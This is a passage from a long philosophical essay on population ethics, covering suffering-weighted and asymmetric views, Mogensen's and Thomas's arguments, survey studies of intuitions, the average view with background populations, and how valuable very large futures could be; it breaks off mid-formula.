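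It is also unclear whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell with a different torture for each person is worse than one where everyone suffers the worst of those tortures. Many readers disagreed, so he suggests a version of the view with many kinds of happiness but only one kind of suffering. But if there is still a limit to how bad suffering can be in total, this makes the earlier problem worse, because any suffering would then reduce how much all further suffering counts.

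A LessWrong commenter on the Forethought draft argues that if animals' experiences are more alike than humans', the view may give factory farming much less weight than a simple sum of suffering would. MacAskill could reply that even billions of similar animals come nowhere near the limit. Still, a caged chicken's suffering is just as bad for that chicken however many others suffer in the same way.

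## Whether good and bad lives, and actual and possible people, count alike

A limit on how much suffering can count is only one way to treat bad lives differently from good ones. A simpler way is to add up welfare but give suffering more weight than happiness. A separate question is whether to count the good lives of people who would not otherwise exist. None of the four imagined futures contains a life with welfare below 0, so we need to add some to see what difference these choices make. Suppose we add 100 billion new people with a welfare of 5 and 10 billion with a welfare of −5 to Shared, without affecting anyone already in it.

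| How we count | Value of Shared before (billions) | Value after (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering equally, new people in full | 90 | 540 |
| Suffering ten times as much | 90 | 90 |
| New good lives not at all | 90 | 40 |
| Suffering ten times as much, and new good lives not at all | 90 | −410 |

### Can happiness make up for suffering?

On the symmetric view, one unit of happiness cancels one unit of suffering, so the new people bring a net gain of 450 billion units. This assumes we can measure both on one scale. A natural way to do this is to rely on people's own judgments. If someone would regard an hour of some pleasure plus an hour of some pain as neutral overall, we can call the two equal and opposite.

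Once we have measured suffering this way, giving it extra weight can override what people think of their own lives. Suppose a woman's life contains 50 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and she is glad to be alive. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, her life scores 50 − 100 = −50, which implies it would have been better if she had never lived. The extra weight is more plausible if it applies only to whole lives below 0, as in the table, because the 10 billion people at −5, unlike the woman, don't have enough happiness to compensate for their suffering.

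*Suffering and happiness* (Vinding 2020) collects arguments against symmetry, including one from the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld. Suppose a harmless drug could give people who already feel fine a joy as intense as the agony of surgery without anaesthesia. Giving them the drug seems much less important than giving surgical patients anaesthesia. But perhaps no joy is that intense, in which case we are comparing a large harm with a smaller benefit. The patients are also much worse off than the people who would take the drug, so anyone who gives priority to the badly off would help the patients first, even if happiness and suffering mattered equally.

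Some philosophers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. Karl Popper wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. Taken literally, his proposal to aim for the least suffering leads to classical negative utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the least total suffering. On this view, the new people make Shared worse because they raise its total suffering from 0 to 50 billion units, and they would do so even if the 100 billion good lives were a thousand times better.

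One reason to accept this is that pleasure may have no positive value of its own. Teo Ajantaival calls such theories minimalist. According to Christoph Fehige, frustrated preferences are bad, but we do no good by creating a new preference and then satisfying it. Lukas Gloor holds that a state of mind is bad if and only if it contains a craving for change. Vinding describes Simon Knutsson as thinking that perfect calm is neutral and that some pleasures of active pursuit are slightly bad because they are mixed with frustration. Minimalists can say that pleasure seems good because it usually relieves some boredom, worry or longing that we had stopped noticing.

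Suppose a man is sitting contentedly in his garden when a neighbour starts to sing beautifully. He wasn't hoping for music, but he enjoys it. A minimalist must say either that his afternoon is no better for the song or that the song relieved a slight discomfort. The first is hard to believe. The second may be true, but if we can always suppose an unnoticed discomfort, no experience could count against the theory.

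The usual objection to negative utilitarianism is that painlessly ending all sentient life would minimise suffering. Vinding replies that other things may matter besides happiness and suffering, such as people's projects and autonomy, and that people who want to reduce suffering have to stay alive to do it. He adds that the symmetric view has a worse implication, since it would approve of killing everyone in agonising ways if enough happy people replaced them. A prohibition on killing would deal with both cases, but a negative utilitarian would still have to welcome an asteroid that killed everyone painlessly. The appeal to other values helps only if they can outweigh suffering, and then we need a further reason to think that happiness can't.

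### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a more moderate claim from premises that many people would accept. The claim is that some lives are so terrible that adding even one of them makes any outcome worse, however many excellent lives we add with it. Milder suffering can still be offset, so the claim need not count against adding the 110 billion people to Shared. Mogensen doesn't say that we should accept it, and is more interested in what we must give up to avoid it. His two key premises are:

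- The torture premise: some number of tortured lives, perhaps 10 billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- The outweighing premise: adding good lives makes things worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, however good the good lives are and however mild the bad ones.

He also assumes completeness, transitivity and separability. The argument then has three steps:

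1. Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as a million slightly bad lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as two million slightly bad ones, and 10 billion would be at least as good as 10 million billion. The torture premise rules this out, and the same reasoning works for any number we choose in place of a million. By completeness, one tortured life is therefore worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
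2. Now add as many excellent lives as you like. By the outweighing premise, there is some number of slightly bad lives, perhaps a trillion, that would make the whole addition bad.
3. Replace that trillion with a single tortured life. By step 1 this makes things worse still, so the excellent lives can't make up for the tortured one.

Some people already believe this conclusion because of stories like Ursula Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, in which the happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in misery. A few citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with them because it is wrong to use the child in this way. Leaving doesn't help her, so it is hard to see their choice as an attempt to make the world better. He then imagines a case in which the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but we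 would have to destroy that happiness to save her. In this case, he no longer feels that her suffering outweighs the city's happiness.

The conclusion is hard to accept because it suggests that it would be better if nobody else were ever born, since some future person will almost certainly have a terrible life. To avoid this, we have to either give up a premise or count only lives of almost unimaginable suffering as tortured, in which case perhaps nobody will ever have one.

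Giving up completeness does little to help. The other premises still imply that there is some number of tortured lives, such as 10 billion, that no number of good lives can make up for. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. On that estimate, we should expect 10 billion tortured lives even if only one person in a billion billion has such a life.

The total view rejects the torture premise. If a tortured life has a welfare of −100 and a slightly bad one has −1, then 10 billion tortured lives total −1,000 billion, so 1,001 billion slightly bad lives are worse. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues don't see what is repugnant about it. Anyone who rejects the original Repugnant Conclusion because they think trivial goods can never add up to great ones will find the reverse harder to accept, since the same seems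 true of trivial harms.

To give up the outweighing premise, we could measure each person's welfare with two numbers, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and another for trivial goods and bads. We would rank outcomes first by their total of deep goods and use the trivial total only to break ties. A single meaningful life would then outweigh any number of lives that are barely not worth living. This may matter a great deal for animals. American farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, and one study found that about 28 per cent of such birds were in some pain from leg problems. Mogensen thinks that if their lives are not worth living, they may be only barely so. In that case, their numbers could make the world bad on balance under the outweighing premise, but without it the best human lives could keep the world good.

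Of these options, giving up the torture premise seems the least objectionable. Slight suffering is still bad for everyone who endures it. If we instead give up the outweighing premise, we have to tell people with bad lives, however many there are, that one excellent life lived by someone else made up for all of theirs.

### Is it good to create a good life?

Narveson's slogan, that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people, concerns lives with welfare above zero. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) explain in *Population ethical intuitions* how this neutrality can follow from a person-affecting view, on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. If existing can't be better for a person than never existing, then creating a happy person is better for nobody, so it doesn't make the outcome better.

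By the same reasoning, creating someone in torment is worse for nobody, which few people can accept. A person-affecting theorist can derive the procreation asymmetry by saying that a bad life is worse for someone than never existing, while a good life is not better. Nebel argues that this view is easier to defend than it looks. But the theorist still has to explain why we can compare never existing with a bad life and not with a good one.

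"Neutral" also can't mean "equally good". Suppose we could create Eve at a welfare of 1 or 10, or create nobody. If creating her at either level were exactly as good as creating nobody, the two levels would be equally good, but Eve is clearly better off at 10.

The non-identity problem adds a difficulty for the view that there is no reason to create good lives. Suppose we can create either Eve, with welfare of 1, or a different woman, with welfare of 10. If we have no reason to create good lives, it is hard to explain why we would have a reason to create the second woman instead of Eve. A theorist could treat the second woman as Eve's counterpart and count her higher welfare as if it were a gain for Eve. This gives the verdict most people want about Clare, that she should wait two months to have a child with a longer life, but it abandons the idea that an improvement must be better for someone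 in particular. Boonin has questioned whether we want this kind of verdict in every case. It doesn't seem wrong, for example, to breed a horse whose life is good for a horse instead of having a child whose life would be much better.

If we accept that creating Eve with a welfare level of 1 is no worse than creating someone else with a level of 10, most ways of making lives better in the far future will not count as improvements, because they also change who will live then. The exceptions are those that prevent bad lives.

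### Thomas's theory

The asymmetry alone doesn't cover risk, although any child might turn out to have a bad life. Thomas (2019) develops it into a complete theory in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. He treats it as a claim about what we ought to do, as far as people's welfare is concerned, not about which outcomes are better. He allows that total welfare may be the right measure of value. One can therefore accept both the total view and the asymmetry by holding that a future with more happy people is better but that we need not bring it about.

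He begins with a simpler theory, which Michael McDermott proposed in 1982. On this theory, the harm to a person in an option is the most by which they could have been better off in another option, counting non-existence as 0. We ought to choose the option with the least total harm to the people who exist in it. Creating someone at −1 then does 1 unit of harm, while failing to create someone at 100 does none. But this theory forbids the addition to Shared, because it harms the 10 billion people at −5 by 50 billion units, which the 100 billion good lives do not offset. If we extend the theory to risk by minimising expected harm, it also forbids having any child with even a tiny chance of a slightly bad life.

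Thomas shows that these two verdicts are closely related. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cat will exist only if we choose to create them, and that three cases are equally likely:

| Person | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Each row is a good gamble for one person. Each column is a group with two good lives and one slightly bad one. If we may create someone who faces the gamble in a row, it seems that we may also create the group in a column. He turns this thought into three principles:

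- Personwise Supervenience: we should treat two choices alike if, for each person, every combination of results across the options is equally likely in both.
- Statewise Supervenience: we should treat two choices alike if, in every possible case, the same number of people face each combination of results, whoever those people are.
- Scale Invariance: multiplying the number of people in every position by the same amount makes no difference.

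Together, these principles imply that what a theory requires when there is no risk determines what it requires in every other case. But some egalitarians will reject Personwise Supervenience, Diamond's concern for fair chances counts against Statewise Supervenience, and variable-value views violate Scale Invariance.

In choices between two options, Thomas lets good lives offset bad ones without creating any requirement of their own. For the addition to Shared, the bad lives provide a reason of strength 50 against it. The good lives, with a strength of 500, cancel that reason but cannot become a reason in favour, so the addition is permissible but not required.

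Thomas calls a theory "wide" if we ought to create a better-off person instead of a different, worse-off one, and "narrow" if we need not. He calls it "soft" if new good lives can offset losses to people who will exist anyway, and "hard" if they can't. Suppose the addition also reduces each of the 10 billion humans in Shared from 8 to 7. A soft view still permits the addition, because the good lives cancel the combined reason of 60 against it. On a hard view they can cancel only the 50 from the bad lives, so the loss of 10 makes the addition wrong. Thomas finds the hard view slightly puzzling, because it is unclear why happy newcomers can justify the existence of people in misery but not a small loss to someone who is doing well.

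Choices with three or more options are harder, because the verdicts can run in a circle. Suppose Adam will exist whatever we do, and we can choose between three outcomes:

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | not born | not born |
| Equal | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Unequal | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On a hard view, we ought to choose Equal over Alone because Adam gains 5, Unequal over Equal because the same three people gain 30 in total, and Alone over Unequal because Adam gains 5. Thomas borrows a solution from voting theory, where majority preferences can also form a circle. A chain of such reasons is as strong as its weakest link, and he rules out an option if a chain leads from it to another option and no chain at least as strong leads back. The reason to choose Unequal over Equal has a strength of 30, but the chain from Unequal back to Equal, through Alone, has a strength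 of only 5. Equal is therefore ruled out, and we may choose either of the others.

He applies the theory to a choice about humanity's future. If we do nothing, there will probably be a vast number of flourishing lives, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a drab future. The drab future has just as many people, but their lives are on average barely worth living and some are bad. We could replace either the chance of extinction or the chance of the drab future with an equal chance of a flourishing future. Either option would make people now alive worse off by the same amount. Both have the same expected total welfare, which is higher than if we do nothing.

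| Theory | What we may do |
|---|---|
| Narrow and soft | Prevent extinction or prevent the drab future |
| Wide and soft | Prevent extinction or prevent the drab future |
| Narrow and hard | Prevent the drab future |
| Wide and hard | Prevent the drab future |

None of the four theories allows us to do nothing, but Thomas thinks it would be hard to change the example so that any of them required us to prevent extinction. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can therefore have strong reasons to care how well people in the far future live without having strong reasons to ensure that those people exist.

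On the narrow theories, this result depends on his assumption that the drab future contains enough bad lives to outweigh the cost to people now alive, and on how offsetting works. If the good lives in the drab future could cancel the bad ones within that future, a narrow and hard theory would require us to do nothing. Thomas tentatively rejects this version because it would allow us to create one person at 5 and another at −1 when we could have created only a different person at 5.

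### What people think about adding lives

Philosophers often defend these principles by saying that most people find them obvious. Caviola and colleagues tested this in nine online experiments with American participants. (Their abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the samples they list for the nine studies total 4,776 before exclusions and 4,191 after.) Most of the studies used a happiness scale from −100 to 100. In studies 2a and 2b, participants rated a change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference.

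| Study | Participants after exclusions | Task | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 474 | Say what share of people, or of each person's time, must be extremely happy and not extremely unhappy for a world to be better than no world | 76% of people, 75% of time |
| 1b | 356 | The same for people, with mild or extreme feelings | 62% to 82% |
| 1c | 278 | The same as 1a, with mild feelings of exactly equal intensity | 62% of people, 60% of time |
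| 2a | 157 | Rate adding one person at 100 or −100 to a million people at 0 | 5.1 if happy, 3.1 if unhappy |
| 2b | 369 | Rate adding one such person to an empty world or to 10 billion people at 0 | Empty: 5.6 and 2.4; full: 4.7 and 3.1 |
| 3a | 789 | Choose between two equally happy or equally unhappy populations, one ten times larger | Preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but 1 billion to 10 billion; always preferred fewer unhappy people |
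| 3b | 825 | Choose between populations with equal totals, such as 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40 | Preferred the better average |
| 3c | 461 | Compare 1,000 people at 100 with more people at a lower level | Preferred 100,000 people at 90, but not a billion at 50 |
| 3d | 482 | Compare 1,000 people at −100 with the same people plus 1,000 less unhappy ones | Preferred to add the unhappy people |

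Study 1c is the best test of whether people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, because participants had to accept that the good and bad feelings were equally intense. A requirement of 62 per cent gives suffering about 1.6 times the weight of happiness. With that weight, adding the 110 billion people to Shared would still raise its value from 90 to about 509. The most common answer was 51 per cent, which gives suffering almost no extra weight.

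The answers in study 1b don't look like plain sums of happiness and suffering. If "mild" meant 1 on the scale and "extreme" meant 100, a plain sum would require over 99 per cent of people to be mildly happy to outweigh extreme suffering in the rest, but participants asked for only 82 per cent. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, a plain sum would require about 1 per cent, but they asked for 62 per cent. Many may simply have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people.

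Their answers also depend on the question. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people demanded a higher proportion of happiness when asked whether they would push a button to create such a world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* gives the average as roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The addition to Shared has only ten good lives for each bad one, far below that average. This may show that people give suffering great weight, or only that they don't want to be responsible for it.

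In studies 2a and 2b, participants thought that adding a happy person made the world better by about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse. This is evidence against the claim that most people find new happy lives neutral. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought it relevant whether the child's life would be full of happiness and whether it would be full of suffering, while 15 per cent thought only the suffering was relevant. But participants in studies 2a and 2b judged which world was better, and Thomas's version of the asymmetry concerns what we ought to do. They could consistently think that a happy child makes the world better and that nobody has to have one.

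The remaining studies give reason to distrust some of these reactions. In study 3d, participants tended to prefer a world with an extra thousand people at −90, close to the worst suffering imaginable, because this raised the average from −100 to −95. Yet when asked in general terms, the same participants said it would be bad to add unhappy people, even if they were less unhappy than average. Caviola and colleagues also told some participants in studies 3c and 3d to follow their first reaction and others to think hard. Those told to think hard gave answers closer to the total view, although in study 3d the difference was clear only for happy populations.

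Some participants also misunderstood the scale. In study 3c, 159 of the 622 people recruited couldn't correctly say what level 0 meant, and 96 of them thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Caviola and colleagues excluded them, but the confusion suggests that abstract numbers are a poor way to find out what people value. David Reinstein, summarising two expert evaluations of the paper, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up studies.

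Even a perfect survey could not show that adding happy people is good, since most people might be wrong. But a survey can weaken an argument that relies on everyone finding a principle obvious, as studies 2a and 2b do for Narveson's slogan. It can also reveal when a reaction depends on the description of a case. The preference for adding people at −90 seems to be one such reaction, because participants rejected it once the question drew their attention to the people being added.

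## What the views say about very large futures

Far more people could live after us than have lived so far, so a criterion that adds up welfare seems to imply that their lives matter more than almost anything else we can affect. Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later defended strong longtermism, roughly the view that the most important feature of many choices we make today is their effect on the far future.

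### The argument from scale

Mogensen starts with cautious figures. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always supports at least a billion people, about 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then have an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million lives. On the total view, this is about as good as saving 100 million lives today.

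If people settle other stars, the numbers become much larger. Tarsney and Thomas quote Bostrom's estimates of at least 10³² century-long human lives, or 10⁵² lives in computer simulations. Bostrom wrote that even if the second figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually imply an expected gain of 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more.

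The argument assumes that we can change the chances of distant outcomes at least slightly, a claim Mogensen leaves to others to defend. It also assumes that helping people who are badly off now isn't the best way to improve the far future. That seems a safe assumption, because it would be a striking coincidence if the same actions were best for both aims.

On the average view, preventing extinction has no value if future people would be exactly as well off as everyone so far. But how well future people live still matters greatly on this view. Suppose a trillion people will ever live, and all of them will have welfare 10 except for 1,000 people now alive, whom an illness will leave at 0 unless we cure them. The cure adds 10,000 units of welfare. Making the 900 billion people still to be born 1 per cent better off would add 90 billion units, so even one chance in eight million of doing so is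 worth more than the cure. The number of people is the same either way, so the average and total views rank the two options the same way.

Someone who thinks that new good lives are neutral and new bad lives are bad can make a similar argument about suffering. In the United States, about 1 in 320,000 newborns has infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which causes a short life of severe suffering. At that rate, 10¹⁶ future births would include over 30 billion cases, and reducing the rate by a third would spare more children than there are people alive today. One could avoid all these conclusions by denying that populations of different sizes can be compared. Mogensen thinks this is hardly plausible, since it implies that a population of blissful people is no better than a slightly larger one whose members only suffer.

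The case for preventing extinction depends most on additive value, meaning that each life adds its own amount to the value of the world, whatever other lives there are. If value is additive, a trillion equally good extra lives add a trillion times as much as one. On the average view, they can't raise the average above their own level of welfare, however many there are.

### How unaffected people change the average view

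Tarsney and Thomas show that this difference can disappear when most people are unaffected by a choice. They call the unaffected people the background population. Suppose the background contains Z people with average welfare c, and we add a group of n people with total welfare T. The average for everyone then changes by

(T − c × n) ÷ (Z + n)

The numerator is the value of the group on a critical-level view with critical level c. If Z is much larger than any group we might add, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the numerator determines the ranking. The average view therefore ranks our options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level equal to the average welfare of the people we can't affect.

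We add a million billion unaffected people to each of the four imagined futures. The table shows the resulting average welfare of everyone who ever lives.

| Future | Unaffected people average 0.5 | Unaffected people average 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vast | 0.500542 | 1.999027 |
| Concentrated | 0.500124 | 2.000108 |
| Shared | 0.500084 | 2.000068 |
| Fallback | 0.500020 | 2.000004 |

If the unaffected people have an average welfare of 0.5, Vast ranks first, because its trillion newcomers at welfare 1 raise the average. If they average 2, the newcomers lower the average and Vast ranks last. The unaffected population doesn't have to be nearly this large. If its average is 0.5, Vast overtakes Concentrated once there are about 287 billion unaffected people.

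The size of the background population also affects how valuable survival is on the average view. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, we can either raise 10 billion living people from welfare 1 to 1.5, or prevent a catastrophe so that 10¹⁷ future people can live at welfare 2. The background population has an average welfare of 0.

| Number of unaffected people | Value of preventing the catastrophe, compared with helping living people |
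|---|---|
| None | About 2 times as great |
| 10¹³ | About 4,000 times as great |
| 10²⁰ | About 40 million times as great |

The last figure is almost exactly what the total view would give. Even with no background population, the average view can require extreme sacrifices. With these numbers, preventing the catastrophe would be worth letting each living person's welfare fall to about −5 million, because the living would be such a small share of the population being averaged.

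When the background population is large enough, variable-value views also behave like a critical-level view, and several egalitarian views behave like a sum that gives extra weight to the worse off. One exception multiplies the welfare of the worst-off person by β, the next worst-off by β², and so on, where β is less than 1. Suppose β is 0.9 and 100 people already have a welfare of 100. This rule ranks adding two people at 99 above adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 comes last and gets almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas show that such a rule can also count adding excellent lives as a loss simply because many slightly better lives already exist, which "seems crazy" to them.

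### Is there such a large background?

About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and far more animals have. Tarsney and Thomas assume that 100 billion mammals were alive at any time during the past 66 million years, and that a tenth of them were replaced each year. That gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals, over 600 times as many as the million billion in the example. Counting vertebrates over the past 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰.

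We might object that a mouse should count for less than a human. If we weight each mammal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and treat mice as typical, the mammals still count for about 2.3 × 10¹³ humans, which is thousands of times the present human population. But it's difficult to justify counting animals for less without also counting some humans for less.

An averagist could instead ignore everyone we can't affect. But someone who wants to make the world better should find it strange to choose an act that makes the whole world worse because it improves the part they can reach. It can also set people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ann acts first and Ben later, and each counts only lives that are still to come:

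- Ann can create one person at 0, whose life will be over before Ben chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later.
- Ben can create three people at 5 or one person at 6.

If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore that life and create one person at 6, which Ann counts as an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will include that life in his average and create three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the person at −1, although both she and Ben would prefer the person at 0 and the three at 5. Ignoring everyone out of reach may not remove the background population anyway, since most choices barely affect how many wild animals will live in the next century or how well they will fare.

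The welfare of the background population is much less certain than its size. If it consists mostly of small animals with short lives, average welfare is probably close to zero, and the average view behaves much like the total view. If the average is −1, however, adding any number of people at −0.5 is an improvement on the average view. If one biosphere in a million produces a civilisation that spreads between stars, most individuals in the universe may belong to alien civilisations, and we have no idea how happy they are.

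This seems a serious problem for anyone using the average view to decide whether Vast is good. The view's answer depends on whether the unaffected population's average welfare is above or below about 1, which nobody is likely to find out. Others could also manipulate the answer. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that people in the Andromeda galaxy accept the total view and want people in the Milky Way to follow it. They could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send proof to the Milky Way, which would bring the averagists there closer to the total view.

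### How good could the future be?

So far, the argument from scale has compared survival with extinction. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the possible value people would achieve if they survived. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. A best feasible future is one that would come about if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of cases. They place other futures on this scale by comparing them with gambles, as in expected utility theory, so a future as good as an even chance of extinction or a best feasible future has a value of 0.5.

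They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. On the total view, if Vast were the best feasible future, Concentrated would have a value of about 0.12 and Shared about 0.09, so neither would be mostly great. This follows from measuring futures against the best that people could achieve, though it seems harsh on Shared, where everyone has a good life.

Many people hold a less demanding view, on which wealth and freedom are enough for a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this easygoing liberalism and imagine a "common-sense utopia" in the solar system, where a hundred billion happy people live at any one time. People are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended, nature is flourishing and animals suffer very little.

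A future could have serious flaws that its inhabitants don't notice, and no choice avoids this risk on every view. The future might be far too small, treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and lose whatever is valuable about human control. Hedonists could think it excellent to create minds that felt constant bliss but had no friends or knowledge, while objective-list theorists could think it terrible. On the total view, the best future might contain enormous numbers of short-lived digital beings, but on a critical-level view each of those lives might be a loss.

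To show how one flaw can ruin a future, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that its value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their figures match a model with five factors:

| Future | Value |
|---|---|
| Average over all futures | 0.03 |
| Better than 75 per cent of futures | 0.034 |
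| Better than 99.9 per cent of futures | 0.48 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of futures in this model have a value of at least 0.24. A future that scores 0.8 on all five factors has a value of only 0.33, and one that scores 1 on four factors but 0.1 on the fifth has a value of 0.1.

The model's result depends heavily on the five factors being independent, but a society that is careful about freedom may also be careful about suffering. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13 per cent of futures would achieve at least half the value of a future better than 99.9 per cent of the others. The factors are probably partly correlated, so great futures may be less rare than the model suggests.

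Critics also object that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. People might spread suffering wildlife to other planets or punish wrongdoers excessively on an enormous scale. If one of the five factors could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, half of all futures would be worse than extinction and the average value would be 0. Doing better on the other factors could then make things worse, because a more powerful society can do more harm. This is a good objection to using the model to judge whether survival is worthwhile, but it strengthens the case for caring about what kind of future people create.

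Another criticism is that the number of factors is arbitrary, because we have no obvious way to count them. With 67 factors, the average future would have less than 10⁻²⁰ of the greatest possible value, which would make improving the future seem vastly more important than surviving. It is therefore better to treat the model as an illustration than as an estimate.

### Which views are hard to satisfy?

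Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for their conclusion without the model. They begin with views, such as the total view, on which the greatest achievable value rises in proportion to resources. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. If people filled the Milky Way with an ideal society and left the rest empty, they would therefore achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

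A future that uses every galaxy can still fall far short of the best one. On a view of this kind, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet, or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube that produces a brief experience of bliss. If people used every galaxy in a way that produced a tenth as much value per unit, the future would be only a tenth as valuable as the best one.

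This matters more if the best uses are far better than nearly all others, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect. They point out that in many areas, such as wealth and scientific citations, a few items account for much of the total. In a preliminary survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what very different minds could experience, but it suggests that the best experiences may be far from typical.

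An upper limit on value probably won't avoid these demands if it applies to the whole universe. The limit is meant to let the first few galaxies of happy people achieve most of what is possible, but the universe may already contain an enormous amount of value elsewhere. A curve that flattens gradually looks almost straight over a short distance, so the limit would then make almost no difference for us. Suppose the value of the universe is x ÷ (x + 1,000), where x is its total welfare, and that aliens have 1,000 units while humans can add one. The second half of the human unit then adds only about one part in 2,000 less value than the first half.

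The limit could instead apply only to what humanity adds. But a view of this kind can prefer one option even when another offers better chances of every level of total value. It also has to combine good and bad. Suppose we apply the function x ÷ (x + 1), and compare 10 units of good and 1 of bad with 5 units of good and no bad:

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good |
|---|---|---|
| Limit good and bad separately, then subtract | 0.41 | 0.83 |
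| Subtract bad from good, then apply the limit | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Limiting the value of good and bad things separately makes a view extremely sensitive to bad things. Suppose the common-sense utopia, around a single star, reaches half the upper limit, and an equal amount of bad reaches half the lower limit. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with good lives, but allowed one star's worth of bad ones, could then reach no more than about half the upper limit overall. MacAskill's Saturation View also limits good and bad separately.

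Subtracting the bad from the good first makes a view easier to satisfy, but it can make a small addition matter more than seems plausible. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled a million galaxies of misery, adding one common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are demanding. Their argument about views proportional to resources is persuasive, but their case against the easier bounded view depends on a perfect balance between vast amounts of good and bad, which is unlikely to arise. Someone who finds easygoing liberalism attractive could reasonably accept what the view implies in that case. Their conclusion also doesn't rule out reaching a great future, since people might aim for one deliberately or trade so that each moral view gets most of what it wants.

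### Fanaticism and bounded value

Proportional views also lead to fanaticism. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of the common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise leads to extinction. If a near-best future uses 20 billion galaxies, the gamble uses 200,000 galaxies in expectation, while the utopia uses part of one solar system. A proportional view therefore strongly favours the gamble, even though extinction is almost certain.

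A bounded view can avoid this. If the common-sense utopia has a value of 0.8, we should accept the gamble only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of success. But a bounded view faces the same dilemma about suffering as the Saturation View. If value has a lower limit, a small good can justify vast extra suffering, but if it has none, a tiny chance of disaster becomes decisive.

A person who is unsure which view is right can still end up with a fanatical policy. Consider a safe option with a 5 per cent chance of a best feasible future, a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A riskier option has a 70 per cent chance of a best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst feasible future. Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's sample figures, three views give these expected values:

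| View | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on good and bad | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

If we simply average the three views, the last one decides the result, but this assumes that all three agree on how much better a best feasible future is than extinction. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. By this method, they should then have given the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions of a known size, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that better methods give the unlimited view more influence, at least when every option is better than extinction. So uncertainty about whether value has limits does not reliably protect against fanaticism.

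### Discounting for extinction alone

Discounting welfare at a fixed yearly rate would reduce the weight of the far future, but it violates anonymity, and the economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928. A better reason to discount is that future people may never exist. If we multiply each generation's welfare by the probability that humanity survives until they are born, we still treat everyone who exists equally. The veil of ignorance leads to the same rule if people behind it assign a lower probability to belonging to a later generation because that generation may never exist. If population size can vary and non-existence counts as 0, the result is the total view adjusted for extinction risk.

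Allowing for extinction risk in later centuries can greatly weaken the argument from scale. If the risk of extinction is M in every century, the expected number of centuries is 1 ÷ M. Mogensen's figures are a billion lives per century for ten million centuries. With a risk of 1 per cent per century, we should expect only 100 centuries and 100 billion lives. Reducing the risk this century by 10⁻⁸ is then worth about 1,000 lives instead of 100 million. Someone who expects an astronomically large future must therefore expect the risk to become very low and stay there.

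Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, combine extinction risk with a scale that runs from average to total welfare. Each period's average welfare receives the weight

(1 − M)ᵗ × (1 + g)^(θt)

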